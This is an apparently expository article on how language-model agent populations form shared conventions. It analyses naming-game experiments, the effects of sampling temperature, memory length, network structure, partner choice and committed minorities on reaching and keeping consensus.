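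A large Qwen group's "her" is still a convention under David Lewis's definition, leaving aside the requirement of common knowledge. The definition otherwise requires only an alternative that members would prefer to follow if nearly everyone else did. "His" is such an alternative, because matching on it earns the same 100 points.

Repeated runs are the more useful of the two tests for a designer, as long as they use the intended group size. In groups of ten GPT-4o agents, "White" wins 28% of the runs that reach consensus, which suggests the choice is fairly open. In a group of a thousand, it practically never wins, and a designer who wanted that word would have to change the model, the options or the agents' starting memories.

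## Changing the randomness of replies

Temperature, the T in the formula for extracted policies, changes how the software draws a reply from the model's probabilities. Unlike the options and the starting memories, it does not change the prompt an agent reads. In the example given with the formula, the agent that says "her" 73% of the time at T = 0.5 would say it almost always at T = 0.05 and 56% of the time at T = 2.0.

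De Nobili and colleagues tested three older, fairly small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 14B) and found that more randomness clearly slowed agreement in only one of them.

### A listener that answers yes or no

Groups of 50 to 150 agents play the classical naming game, except that a language model checks whether the listener has the speaker's word. The program shows the model the listener's list and the word, and the model answers yes or no. A speaker with an empty list gets a word from a pool of 10,000 English words, and the game ends when only one word is left in the whole group.

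Two probabilities describe the listener. It says yes to a word already on its list with probability π and to any other word with probability φ.

| | Listener says yes | Listener says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Word is on its list** | Both agents keep only that word (π) | Nothing changes (1 − π) |
| **Word is not on its list** | Both agents keep only that word, so the listener loses its whole list (φ) | The listener adds the word (1 − φ) |

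In the classical game (π = 1, φ = 0), the model never chooses a name, so temperature affects only whether agents accept words.

The wording of the prompt is a weak point. The question is "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the word being considered, but answering no adds the word. A model that took the question literally would answer yes to new words and no to words it already had, the reverse of what the game needs. De Nobili and colleagues accept that another wording could change both rates, but they did not try one. Their values of π and φ therefore describe how each model answers this particular question.

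### When a small lead grows

Suppose only two words, A and B, are left. Let x be the share of agents that hold only A, y the share that hold only B, and z the share that hold both. The table gives the average change in the number of A-only agents for each type of encounter. Encounters not listed leave that number unchanged.

| Speaker holds | Listener holds | How often | Average change in A-only agents |
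|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | xy | φ |
| B | A | xy | −1 |
| A | both | xz | π |
| both | A | xz | (π − 1)/2 |
| both | B | yz | φ |
| both | both | z² | π |

In the fourth row, the speaker says A half the time. If the listener accepts it, which happens with probability π, the speaker drops B and becomes an A-only agent. The other half of the time, the speaker says B, and the listener stops being A-only whatever it answers. The average change is therefore π/2 − 1/2.

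Multiplying each change by its frequency and adding up the rows gives

dx/dt = −(1 − φ)xy + ((3π − 1)/2)xz + φyz + πz².

One unit of time is as many encounters as there are agents. The equation for B is the same with x and y swapped:

dy/dt = −(1 − φ)xy + ((3π − 1)/2)yz + φxz + πz².

Now let u = x − y be A's lead over B. When the second equation is subtracted from the first, the xy and z² terms cancel, which leaves

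du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u.

As long as some agents hold both words, z is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of the bracket, 3π − 2φ − 1. If it is positive, any lead grows and one word takes over, and if it is negative, leads shrink and the group drifts back towards an even split. Accepting known words therefore helps a group agree. Accepting unknown words hinders agreement because agents that hold both words say A and B equally often, so the larger camp loses more members.

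When φ = 0, the condition becomes π > 1/3. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues had already found this threshold in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*, for simulated agents that sometimes fail to commit to a word they know. Just below the threshold, two words survive indefinitely, although individual agents keep switching between them. Further below, more words survive.

The condition gives these values for the three models:

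| Model and temperature | π | φ | 3π − 2φ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, every temperature | about 1 | about 0 | about 2 |
| Phi-3, T = 0.05 | about 0.75 | about 0 | about 1.25 |
| Phi-3, T = 2.0 | about 0.30 | about 0 | about −0.1 |
| Llama, T = 2.0, early in the game | about 0.55 | about 0.50 | about −0.35 |

The last row combines Llama's early φ with the level at which its π settled. As the game went on, φ fell, and the condition turns positive once φ drops below about 0.33. On this account, a Llama group at high temperature makes little progress in its early rounds and then starts to agree.

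### The response of each model

De Nobili and colleagues ran each model at 11 temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0, with 10 to 15 runs per setting. They fitted the curve t = Ae^(aT), where t is the number of encounters before consensus and T is the temperature. A positive value of a means that the group takes longer to reach consensus at higher temperatures.

| Model | π from lowest to highest temperature | φ | Slope a | Effect on time to consensus |
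|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 to 0.55 | rises with temperature | 0.67 ± 0.14 | about four times as long at the highest temperature |
| Mistral 7B | about 1 throughout | brief early peak of up to 0.15 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | almost none |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.75 to 0.30 | 0 to about 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.31 | slowest at the lowest temperature in groups of 150 |

As expected, Llama agents at high temperatures missed words they knew and accepted words they didn't, and both errors slow agreement. Temperature also seems to matter more in larger groups. Doubling the number of Llama agents multiplied the time to consensus by about 2.5 at low temperatures and by about 4 at T = 2.0, but the groups ranged only from 50 to 150 agents, so this pattern may not hold in larger ones.

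The temperature formula explains why changing the temperature barely affected Mistral. For a model to say yes 99% of the time at T = 2.0, "yes" must outscore "no" by about 9, and with a gap that large, no temperature in the tested range makes much difference. The small effect that did appear went the other way, with slightly more errors early in the game at T = 0.05 than at T = 2.0.

Phi-3 mostly said no, almost never accepting an unknown word but also rejecting many words it already had. The drop in π to 0.30 is odd, because raising the temperature on a choice between yes and no should move each answer's probability towards 50%. The agents' lists may have differed between temperatures. The software may also have drawn tokens other than yes or no at T = 2.0, and the paper does not explain how the software would have counted them.

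### Phi-3 against the equations

The condition's predictions for Phi-3 are wrong at both ends of the range. At T = 2.0, it predicts that a very large group will stay split, with about 26% of agents holding only A, 26% only B and 49% both, but the groups of 150 reached consensus.

The equations describe averages in an infinitely large group and leave out chance. In a finite group, a run of chance encounters can lead everyone to settle on one word. The group then stays there, because speakers can send only words they hold and nobody holds any other word.

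The threshold is lower in smaller groups. Brigatti and Hernández (2016), in *Finite size scaling analysis of a nonequilibrium phase transition in the naming game model*, simulated agents with φ = 0 that talked only to their four neighbours on a square grid. Their fitted curve gives a threshold of about 0.28 for 400 agents and about 0.33 for very large groups, so a π of 0.30 would be enough in the smaller group. These figures don't transfer directly to De Nobili and colleagues' game, in which any two agents can meet.

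Luck is probably not the full explanation, though. Brigatti and Hernández ran their simulations for 40 billion steps. A rough calculation that adds chance to the two-word equations suggests 150 agents with π fixed at 0.30 would need about a million encounters to reach consensus by luck, but Phi-3 groups at T = 2.0 had fallen to about one word per agent after roughly 10,000 encounters.

More likely, π was higher while the outcome was still open. De Nobili and colleagues mention that the rates changed over time, and 0.30 is only the level where π settled. Late in a game, most listeners hold one word and hear it again. Answering no then changes nothing, but it still counts as a missed acceptance and lowers the measured π. Measuring π separately for listeners with one word and listeners with several would show whether this happened.

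At T = 0.05 the prediction is wrong in the opposite direction. A value of 1.25 predicts easy agreement, but groups of 150 had not reached consensus when the runs stopped at 175,000 encounters. According to the paper's abstract, consensus is always reached, and the discussion repeats this for every temperature. The unfinished runs contradict that claim, although they might have reached consensus with more time.

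De Nobili and colleagues attribute the slowness to long lists. Agents at T = 0.05 held more than 30 words each on average, while the average at T = 2.0 peaked at fewer than four, so the agents at T = 0.05 had many more words to discard. It is not obvious why a listener that accepts 75% of known words would build up such a long list. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a model at a very low temperature gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question. A listener that rejects a known word once would then keep rejecting it until its list changes. At T = 2.0, the listener has a new chance to accept the word at each encounter. An average π of 0.75 could therefore come from a mixture of words that an agent always accepts and words that it never accepts, whereas the equations assume an independent draw each time.

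The list lengths are hard to interpret. At about 70,000 encounters, agents held around 34 words each, but only about seven different words seem to have been left in the group. Either the lists contained repeats or the two averages combine finished and unfinished runs differently. According to the paper's description of the rules, the listener adds the word after any "no", but according to a figure caption, the list stays unchanged if the listener already knows the word. If the code followed the description, refusals alone would have lengthened the lists, and Phi-3's slowness at low temperature could partly result from the program.

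The fitted slope for Phi-3, 0.43, also conflicts with these runs. It implies that consensus takes longer at higher temperatures, but groups of 150 took longest at the lowest temperature. The slope is an average over five group sizes, so smaller groups may have behaved differently. The times plotted for settings with unfinished runs are also lower limits, which makes the lowest temperature look faster than it was and probably raises the slope. De Nobili and colleagues describe the uncertainty range as overlapping zero, but 0.43 ± 0.31 runs from 0.12 to 0.74. A range twice as wide would include zero, so the direction of the effect is uncertain for this model.

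### When agents have preferences of their own

In other experiments, temperature acts on a choice between options rather than on accepting a word, and the model's own preferences become more important. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a square grid, showed each one its four neighbours' answers (yes or no), and asked which answer it would like to have. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 mini. The study separates two influences by fitting

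log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Jk),

where h is the model's own preference for "yes", J is the pull of the neighbours, and k is the number of neighbours that say yes minus the number that say no.

For Llama at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. If all four neighbours answer no, the log-odds are 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still answers yes about 94% of the time. A Llama group would look united at low temperature, but mainly because every copy of the model is biased toward the same word. Raising the temperature weakened this bias in Llama and Phi-4 mini, and agreement fell. Mistral groups stayed almost fully aligned even at T = 3.2.

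De Nobili and colleagues suggest that insensitivity to temperature may be a lasting trait of some models, since Mistral showed it in both studies. But the causes seem to differ. On the grid, Mistral's preference for one answer outweighed the influence of its neighbours. In the naming game, it answered "yes" to known words and "no" to unknown ones, which a general preference for "yes" can't explain.

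Small changes in temperature may not matter much in newer models either. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how likely an agent is to adopt an opinion as more of the group comes to hold it. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, this likelihood was nearly the same at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at each level of support, across three pairs of opinions. But that temperature range is narrow. Llama's large slowdown in the naming game built up over a range nearly five times as wide.

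Temperature could have a stronger effect when agents choose which name to say. In Tanaka's model, agents begin with no preference, and consensus starts because each agent sends one sampled word instead of its full set of probabilities. The listener learns from that word even though it was chosen by chance. If agents sent the full probabilities, a group with no preference would stay evenly split.

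In the same theory, temperatures below 1 enlarge small leads and temperatures above 1 reduce them. For example, an agent that leans 60% to 40% towards "done" says "done" 69% of the time at T = 0.5 but only 55% of the time at T = 2.0. Its listeners therefore hear a stronger or weaker preference than the agent has. De Nobili and colleagues' experiment could not show this effect, because their program picked the speaker's word at random from its list at every temperature.

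### A setting that newer models are losing

Temperature used to be one of the easiest knobs to apply to any model, but some providers now discourage or ignore it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless a model's reasoning effort is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit it, and some values return an error. Google ignores it starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its future models will reject requests that include it.

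So temperature is no longer model-agnostic even in use, though designers can still set it on models they run themselves. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash currently ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, so a researcher who varied it could easily conclude that the model was as insensitive to temperature as Mistral.

Google recommends written instructions with explicit rules for designers who want more predictable replies. This makes the rates π and φ more interesting than temperature itself, because other knobs might also change them.

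### How a schema could change the same rates

De Nobili and colleagues suggest that message schemas, memory and network structure each affect some part of π and φ. They cite the SIGN tag as an example, but SIGN's agents did not accept or reject words, so its results can't be converted into these rates. No published study seems to have measured π and φ with and without a schema.

Suppose the agents in a large group run on a model that often rejects words on their lists. One designer adds a required field in which the listener first records whether the word is on its list. Another uses a form that makes the listener more likely to accept any word.

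| Hypothetical group | π | φ | 3π − 2φ − 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No schema | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.14 | stays split |
| Field for checking the list | 0.50 | 0.02 | +0.46 | agrees on one word |
| Form that encourages "yes" | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.20 | stays split |

Both schemas raise π by the same amount, but only the first moves the group across the line. Each extra point of φ cancels two thirds of a point of π, so a schema that makes agents more agreeable in general can leave the group no better off. The first schema would not help a model like Mistral, whose π is already about 1.

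A designer could check this before building anything, since De Nobili and colleagues point out that a small set of test prompts is enough to estimate both rates. Testing 200 known words and 200 unknown ones would give 3π − 2φ − 1 to within about 0.2, which is enough to tell the first two rows of the table apart. The prompts should include short and long lists, and each question should be repeated several times. Otherwise the average could hide what may have happened to Phi-3 at low temperature, when the group failed to agree even though the acceptance rate looked high enough.

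## Setting how much agents remember and whom they meet

Some providers now ignore temperature settings, but a designer can still choose which past encounters to include in a prompt and which agents meet. These two settings interact, so a memory length that suits one network can be a poor choice for another.

### Memory on eight small networks

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight fixed networks. Each agent met only its three neighbours. In each round, the program picked one link at random, and the two agents on it chose among ten letters, with the same payoffs as in Ashery and colleagues' game. Each agent's prompt showed its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 rounds, for a total of 432 runs. Each agent had about 200 encounters per run. In 2,000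 first choices with an empty memory, the model showed no significant preference for any letter.

In the four networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralized, few of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, and the two most distant agents are three to six steps apart. The other four, which they call centralized, are better described as clustered, because no agent has more links than any other and an agent's neighbours are often linked to each other. The two most distant agents in these networks are six to nine steps apart.

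A run counts as settled once the number of names in use stays no more than half a name above its final level. A group can therefore settle without agreeing, for example if it stops changing with three names still in use.

| Network | Memory | Rounds to settle | Successful encounters, last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralized | 5 | 482 | 91.5% |
| Decentralized | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
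| Clustered | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Clustered | 5 | 284 | 90.6% |
| Clustered | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

When agents remembered ten encounters instead of two, decentralized groups took about 50% longer to settle. Clustered groups settled nearly five times faster, but they remained divided over which name to use. Longer memory left more names in use on both kinds of network, and clustered networks always had more than decentralized ones.

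A network with this division can still have a high success rate. A network of 16 agents with three neighbours each has 24 links. If the two halves use different names and only two links join them, the other 22 links connect agents that agree, so 92% of encounters succeed. But only 47% of all possible pairs of agents use the same name.

The finding that more memory speeds up settling in clustered networks is more reliable than the finding that it slows settling in decentralized ones. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert widened the margin from half a name to one name, settling times in clustered groups still fell steeply, from 424 rounds with a memory of two to 93 with five and 70 with ten. The times for decentralized groups became 303, 210 and 322 rounds, so groups with a memory of five settled first, and groups with a memory of ten took only 6% longer than groups with a memory of two.

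How long the division lasts is also uncertain. The runs covered 100 population rounds, whereas *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* gives simulated groups up to 100,000 before counting them as having failed to converge.

### Why long memories preserve a border

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under fictitious play, an agent picks the name it remembers its partners using most often. Under reinforcement learning, it picks the name that has earned it the most points. Fictitious play fit the choices better at all three memory lengths.

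This rule helps explain the division. Suppose an agent has two neighbours in its own cluster that always say C and one in another cluster that always says D. If the agent copies the most common name in its memory and breaks ties at random, it will say D a third of the time with a memory of two, but only 14% of the time with a memory of ten. Short memories therefore let names keep spreading between clusters until one can eventually take over, while an agent with a long memory usually sticks to its own cluster's name.

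This may also be why clustered groups with short memories took 926 rounds to settle. They ended with fewer names than groups with long memories, so they probably spent some of that time merging names. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest instead that two encounters give an agent too little information to commit to a local name.

The agents' success rates fit this account. In all eight networks, agents that connected different parts of the network succeeded less often than the rest, and the gap was larger with a memory of five or ten than with a memory of two. Agents in tightly knit neighbourhoods succeeded more often, and a longer memory increased their advantage. The prompt listed partners' past choices without identifying the partners, so a border agent could not learn to say C to some neighbours and D to others.

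The evidence from other models is limited. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94%. But Ashery and colleagues' two-name game showed that small differences in how models respond to a memory can change which name a group adopts, so only complete runs with those two models would establish whether memory has the same effect on them.

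Clustering divided groups in studies that predate language-model agents. In simulations of the classical naming game, *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* (Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2006) found that clustering speeds up local agreement but delays global agreement, and that tightly knit communities can keep different words for a long time. Centola and Baronchelli ran the game with people in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015). According to Pacific Standard's *Whence ‘Spam’?*, randomly paired players all settled on one name within two dozen rounds, while players with a few fixed neighbours developed a dominant name alongside less common ones.

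Results about memory are harder to carry over from the classical naming game, where memory means the number of words an agent can hold. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) reports that limiting this number generally slows consensus. Shortening the record of encounters, however, sped up consensus among Gemini agents in decentralized networks.

### Memory when agents can gain by cheating

In games where an agent can gain at its partner's expense, a longer record also includes harms from earlier rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had groups of two or three agents play four such games for up to 500 rounds, using seven open-weight models. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. For example, GPT-OSS-20B agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated 92% of the time when they saw two past rounds and 21% when they saw 80. In the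 other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every memory length.

The content of the record mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length that was full of cooperation, much of the lost cooperation returned.

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found that cooperation declined steeply at much shorter memory lengths. They gave 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents personality scores and let them move around a plane, playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with nearby agents. Cooperation fell from 90% with no memory to 26% when agents remembered one encounter per neighbour and 8% when they remembered three. When the prompt assigned no personalities, the agents largely kept cooperating.

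Agents with no memory mostly defected in Liu and colleagues' games, but on Hishiki and colleagues' plane they cooperated more than agents with memory. The agents on the plane could see their neighbours' current choices, which may explain the difference. A memory length tuned on one task is therefore a poor guide to the best length for another.

### Pairing agents that are already similar

In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) made the choice of partner depend on the preferences the agents had formed. Ten agents chose among ten invented labels, such as "sol" and "vel", for 200 rounds, with up to five meetings per round. The prompt showed the last 3 or 10 encounters, or none. The main group mixed four models that are now old, with three agents each on Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2 7B, and two each on Yi-1.5 6B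 and TinyLlama 1.1B.

Each label is a single token for all four models, so the researchers could read a model's score for every label, as Flint and colleagues did for pairs of words. The similarity rule uses these scores:

1. In the opening round, any two agents may meet.
2. After each round, the program turns every agent's ten scores into probabilities and measures how far apart the agents are.
3. Two agents may meet in the next round only if their distance is below a threshold.
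4. The program pairs agents that are allowed to meet until no such pair is left. The others sit out.

If two groups start to prefer different labels, they soon stop meeting, and neither sees the other's label again. But the rule also leaves some agents without partners. To separate these effects, Saab and Abdallah replayed all 189 runs in two ways. One replay kept each round's participants but shuffled who met whom. The other kept only the number of meetings and spread them evenly over all ten agents. The table shows how many runs ended with all ten agents using the same label. The figures for seed 11 (a seed is the number that starts the random draws) come from subtracting the other rows from the totals.

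| Runs | Similar partners | Same participants, shuffled | Meetings spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, seed 11 (42 runs) | 21 | 31 | 26 |
| With memory, seeds 12 and 13 (84 runs) | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Without memory (63 runs) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 189 runs | 21 | 31 | 78 |

Similar partners and unequal participation both seem to reduce agreement. In the runs with memory, 40% of agent pairs had matching labels at the end under the similarity rule, compared with 51% when partners were shuffled and 85% when meetings were spread evenly.

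The results vary by seed. With seed 11, all ten agents met someone in every round, so the two replays differ only by chance, and both beat the similarity rule. With seeds 12 and 13, there were only 1.7 meetings per round on average, and some agents had no meetings for almost the entire run. With those two seeds, shuffling partners never produced consensus, while spreading the meetings produced it in 62% of runs. The seed also fixes the order of the labels in each prompt, so runs that share a seed are not independent, and there are only three seeds.

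The results for seed 11 look odd because every agent had a partner at all seven thresholds, while a strict threshold should leave some without one. One example run, apparently from this seed, ended with the ten agents in eight unconnected groups, so at most two pairs could form. Saab and Abdallah later repeated the grid with an adjusted measure of similarity. With memory, there were then an average of 1.7 meetings per round across all three seeds, and no run reached consensus even briefly. Perhaps the original seed-11 runs paired leftover agents at random, as the study's other pairing rules do. If so, the 21 successes, none of which lasted through the final 20 rounds, are not evidence about the similarity rule.

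Runs in which every agent met someone give better evidence about partner choice. When the program paired all ten agents each round but kept partners as similar as possible, none of 27 runs reached consensus. Pairing agents from different groups led to consensus much more often. When agents had memory, 14 of 18 runs reached consensus with groups defined by scores, and another 14 of 18 did with groups defined by visible labels.

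A rule that selected partners at a moderate distance succeeded in only 3 of 18 runs. One reason was that the models had different default preferences, so the distance between two agents partly reflected which models they ran on. After Saab and Abdallah removed these defaults from the distance measure, the same rule succeeded in 11 of 18 runs.

Without memory, no pairing rule produced lasting agreement, although a few runs agreed briefly. In SIGN, too, memory added more to agreement than the tag did. To agree, the agents needed to see their partners' labels. When Saab and Abdallah replaced those labels with "[hidden]" but left the rest of each record in place, the groups they tested did not agree in any round. Shuffling the order of an agent's own records did little harm in the same tests.

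### Agreement in labels and in scores

All ten agents can say "sol" while their models differ in how strongly they favour it. To detect this, Saab and Abdallah compared the agents' probabilities for all ten labels. For two agents with probabilities p and q, and with m as the average of the two, the distance is

D = √(½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)),

where each sum runs over the ten labels. They usually linked two agents if D was at most 0.25 and called the group connected if a chain of links joined everyone.

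Suppose agent A gives "sol" 90% and "vel" 10%, agent B gives them 75% and 25%, and agent C gives them 55% and 45%. The distances are 0.14 between A and B, 0.15 between B and C, and 0.29 between A and C. A and C alone would not be connected, although both prefer "sol". Adding B connects them, although the distance between them is still 0.29. At a temperature of 0.1, the lowest in the study, even C would say "sol" 88% of the time, so an observer would rarely see the difference.

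TinyLlama groups with a memory of three encounters and random partners ended in visible agreement in eight of nine runs, but their scores were connected in only two. In at least six runs, then, agents shared a label but had different dispositions. With a memory of ten, all nine runs ended with both kinds of agreement. Yi groups with memory showed the reverse mismatch in one of 18 runs. All 18 ended with connected scores, but one lacked a shared label, probably because an agent occasionally drew an unlikely label.

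These scores depend on the current prompt, including the record of recent encounters, so they don't show what an agent would prefer without that memory. Groups without such a record never ended in agreement, so erasing it would probably undo the convention even where labels and scores both agreed.

It is also unclear how much warning the scores give. Saab and Abdallah continued some runs from a point where the agents visibly agreed. Agreement later broke down in 5 of the 8 groups with disconnected scores, compared with 7 of the 73 with connected scores. The difference is suggestive, but eight groups is a very small sample. When the researchers made one agent give a different label once, both kinds of group usually recovered quickly.

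Newer models can also hide a difference when they join a majority. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", where the answer depends on Spain, which nobody mentions. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Agents went along with the wrong answer 8% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B, 25% on Gemma-4-E4B, 39% on Qwen3.6-27B and 90% on Llama 3.1 8B.

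Ni and Zou then used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In agents that had given in, the unspoken link (here Spain) appeared among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated name did. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3 for Llama. Ni and Zou describe the link as a represented premise, not a belief. The questions also have correct answers, unlike the choice of a name in a naming game.

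Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when Ni and Zou hid its earlier answer from the prompt, compared with 8% when the prompt showed it. A designer who shortens memory to save tokens could therefore make agents much easier to sway.

However, a single internal reading is weak evidence of hidden dissent. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue about matters of opinion and measured an internal signal of agreement (*Seeing the Forest for the Trees*). Within individual conversations, the signal changed direction in more than half of the turns. Only its average over many conversations followed the models' stated agreement, and it lagged after a change of position.

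### Reaching agreement and keeping it

Saab and Abdallah also tested groups in which all ten agents ran on the same model and met at random. The table covers the runs with memory, 18 per model.

| Model | Reached consensus at some point | Consensus in the final round | Connected scores in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 18 | 18 |
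| Qwen2.5 14B | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18 | 18 | 18 |

If each run were stopped at its first consensus, all five models would be rated equally. But on the 14B model, agreement kept breaking down, although no agent was deliberately opposing it. Six of the 18 groups ended in consensus, and none stayed in agreement throughout the last 20 rounds. Longer memory seemed to make this worse. Five of nine runs with a memory of three ended in consensus, compared with one of nine with a memory of ten.

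Model size can't explain why the 14B groups lost their agreement, since both smaller and larger versions kept theirs. The scores at first consensus didn't predict the loss either. Saab and Abdallah compared 72 runs on each of the 14B and 32B models, using random pairing and the three rules that bring different agents together. At first consensus, 14B agents gave their top label an average probability of 98.6%, slightly more than the 97.8% for 32B agents, and the 14B groups' scores were connected more often. Yet every 14B group later lost its consensus, and they spent 53% of the remaining rounds without it, while only three of the 32B groups ever lost theirs.

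Part of the cause seems to be how the models weigh conflicting records. Saab and Abdallah showed each model two records of one label and one of another. When the single record was the newest, the 14B model preferred its label in 92% of prompts, compared with 25% for the 32B model. When it was the oldest, neither model preferred its label in more than 0.1% of prompts. When the newest record was outnumbered four to one, the 14B model still preferred its label in 69% of prompts, and the 32B model in 3%. An agent in a 14B group can therefore adopt a stray label from one partner and pass it on to the next.

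To test this in groups, the researchers gave the agents ten rounds of invented records, all showing "sol". For the next ten rounds, some agents also saw one showing "vel". When the "vel" record was the newest, agreement broke in all 18 runs on each model. When it was the oldest, agreement broke in 10 of 18 runs on the 14B model and in none on the 32B model.

All of these groups, including those on the 14B model, later returned to "sol" and kept it through the final 20 rounds. So the order of records can explain how agreement breaks, but not why ordinary 14B groups keep losing it. The invented start may have helped the 14B groups keep "sol", or that label may be easier for this model to keep.

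The game's prompts list the newest encounter at the top. If the tests used the same layout, the 14B model may favour whatever comes first in the list, regardless of when it happened. A designer could easily check this by reversing the list.

### Groups that mix models

How well a model coordinates with copies of itself doesn't predict how well it will coordinate in a mixed group. With a memory of three and random pairing, groups that combined the 32B, 14B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 reached a lasting consensus in all three runs. Groups in which two TinyLlama agents replaced two of the 7B agents did the same. When the two replacements were Yi agents, all three runs reached consensus at some point but none kept it, although Yi agents coordinate well with each other.

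In another mixture, with three agents each on Qwen2.5 32B and 7B and two each on Yi and TinyLlama, all three runs with random pairing ended with the two Yi agents on "vel" and the other eight on "sol". During these runs, Yi agents saw agents on other models use a different label about a thousand times, but they used that label in the next round only 2% of the time. When agents on other models saw a Yi agent use a different label, they used it in the next round 0.6% of the time.

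More meetings would probably not have helped, because the agents received each other's labels and did not follow them. In separate tests with three identical records, all the Qwen2.5 models always followed the label shown. Yi followed "sol" in 15 of 30 prompts and "vel" in 22. TinyLlama always followed "sol" and never "vel". The same memory setting therefore lets models influence one another by different amounts, so a designer has to test the actual mixture of models.

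### When one of the answers is correct

Saab and Abdallah also replaced the invented labels with answers to multiple-choice questions. Six Qwen2.5 7B agents, each with a memory of three, exchanged only their chosen letters for 20 rounds. They answered 295 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and 100 from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers picked the MMLU questions on which the model was least certain.

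| Test and pairing rule | Correct answers at the end | All agree on the right answer | All agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, similar partners | 87.0% | 80.3% | 5.5% |
| ARC, random partners | 87.5% | 82.3% | 7.4% |
| ARC, partners from different groups | 88.1% | 83.4% | 7.1% |
| MMLU, similar partners | 33.3% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| MMLU, random partners | 33.9% | 13.8% | 27.8% |
| MMLU, partners from different groups | 33.6% | 12.5% | 29.5% |

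On the MMLU questions, pairing agents with random partners instead of similar ones raised the share of runs ending in full agreement from 26% to 42%. Accuracy barely changed, because most of the additional agreement was on wrong answers. When a team needs the right answer, some remaining disagreement could be more useful than full agreement, since it indicates that the question needs another look.

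Having agents exchange short reasons, written before they chose, had a larger effect on accuracy. They ended with 43.0% of the MMLU answers correct, compared with 36.6% when they chose first and explained afterwards. Accuracy was still 42.4% when the program attached each reason to an answer record it didn't belong to. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from writing before answering, as in the experiments on structured formats, rather than from learning from other agents' arguments. This comparison used only one seed and one temperature, and on the easier ARC questions the three conditions differed by at most one percentage point.

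## Whether a convention survives agents that refuse to follow it

The two Yi agents that kept saying "vel" while eight others said "sol" held out by accident. To find a convention's critical mass, researchers deliberately add a committed minority of agents that never change their choice.

Ashery and colleagues ran the test with the names Q and M:

1. Every agent starts with a memory full of successful encounters on one name, as if the group had agreed on it long ago.
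2. The researchers add agents that always say the other name.
3. Agents keep meeting at random, and the ordinary ones respond to what they remember.
4. For most models, the new name has to take over within 30 population rounds, or about 60 encounters per agent.
5. The researchers repeat the test with different numbers of committed agents to find the smallest number that succeeds.

A simple rule shows why the outcome can change abruptly. Suppose each ordinary agent says whichever name most of its last five partners used. Let c be the share of committed agents and x the share of all agents saying the new name. In a large group, x stops changing when

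x = c + (1 − c)(10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵).

The long bracket is the probability that at least three of five partners said the new name. If 15% of agents are committed, the new name stalls at about 20% of the group, but at 18% it spreads to everyone because each convert makes further conversions more likely. The critical mass under this rule is about 17%.

### From one agent in 48 to two thirds of the group

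Language models don't all follow the same rule, and their critical masses differ enormously. M is the name that groups usually settled on when they started with empty memories.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

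The often-quoted range of 2% to 67% comes from this table. The 2% figure comes from three runs with a single agent among 48. Agents in those groups remembered three encounters instead of five, which probably made their conventions easier to overturn. The 67% figure is a majority, not a minority. All of these figures also depend on the time limit, since a smaller minority might succeed if it had longer.

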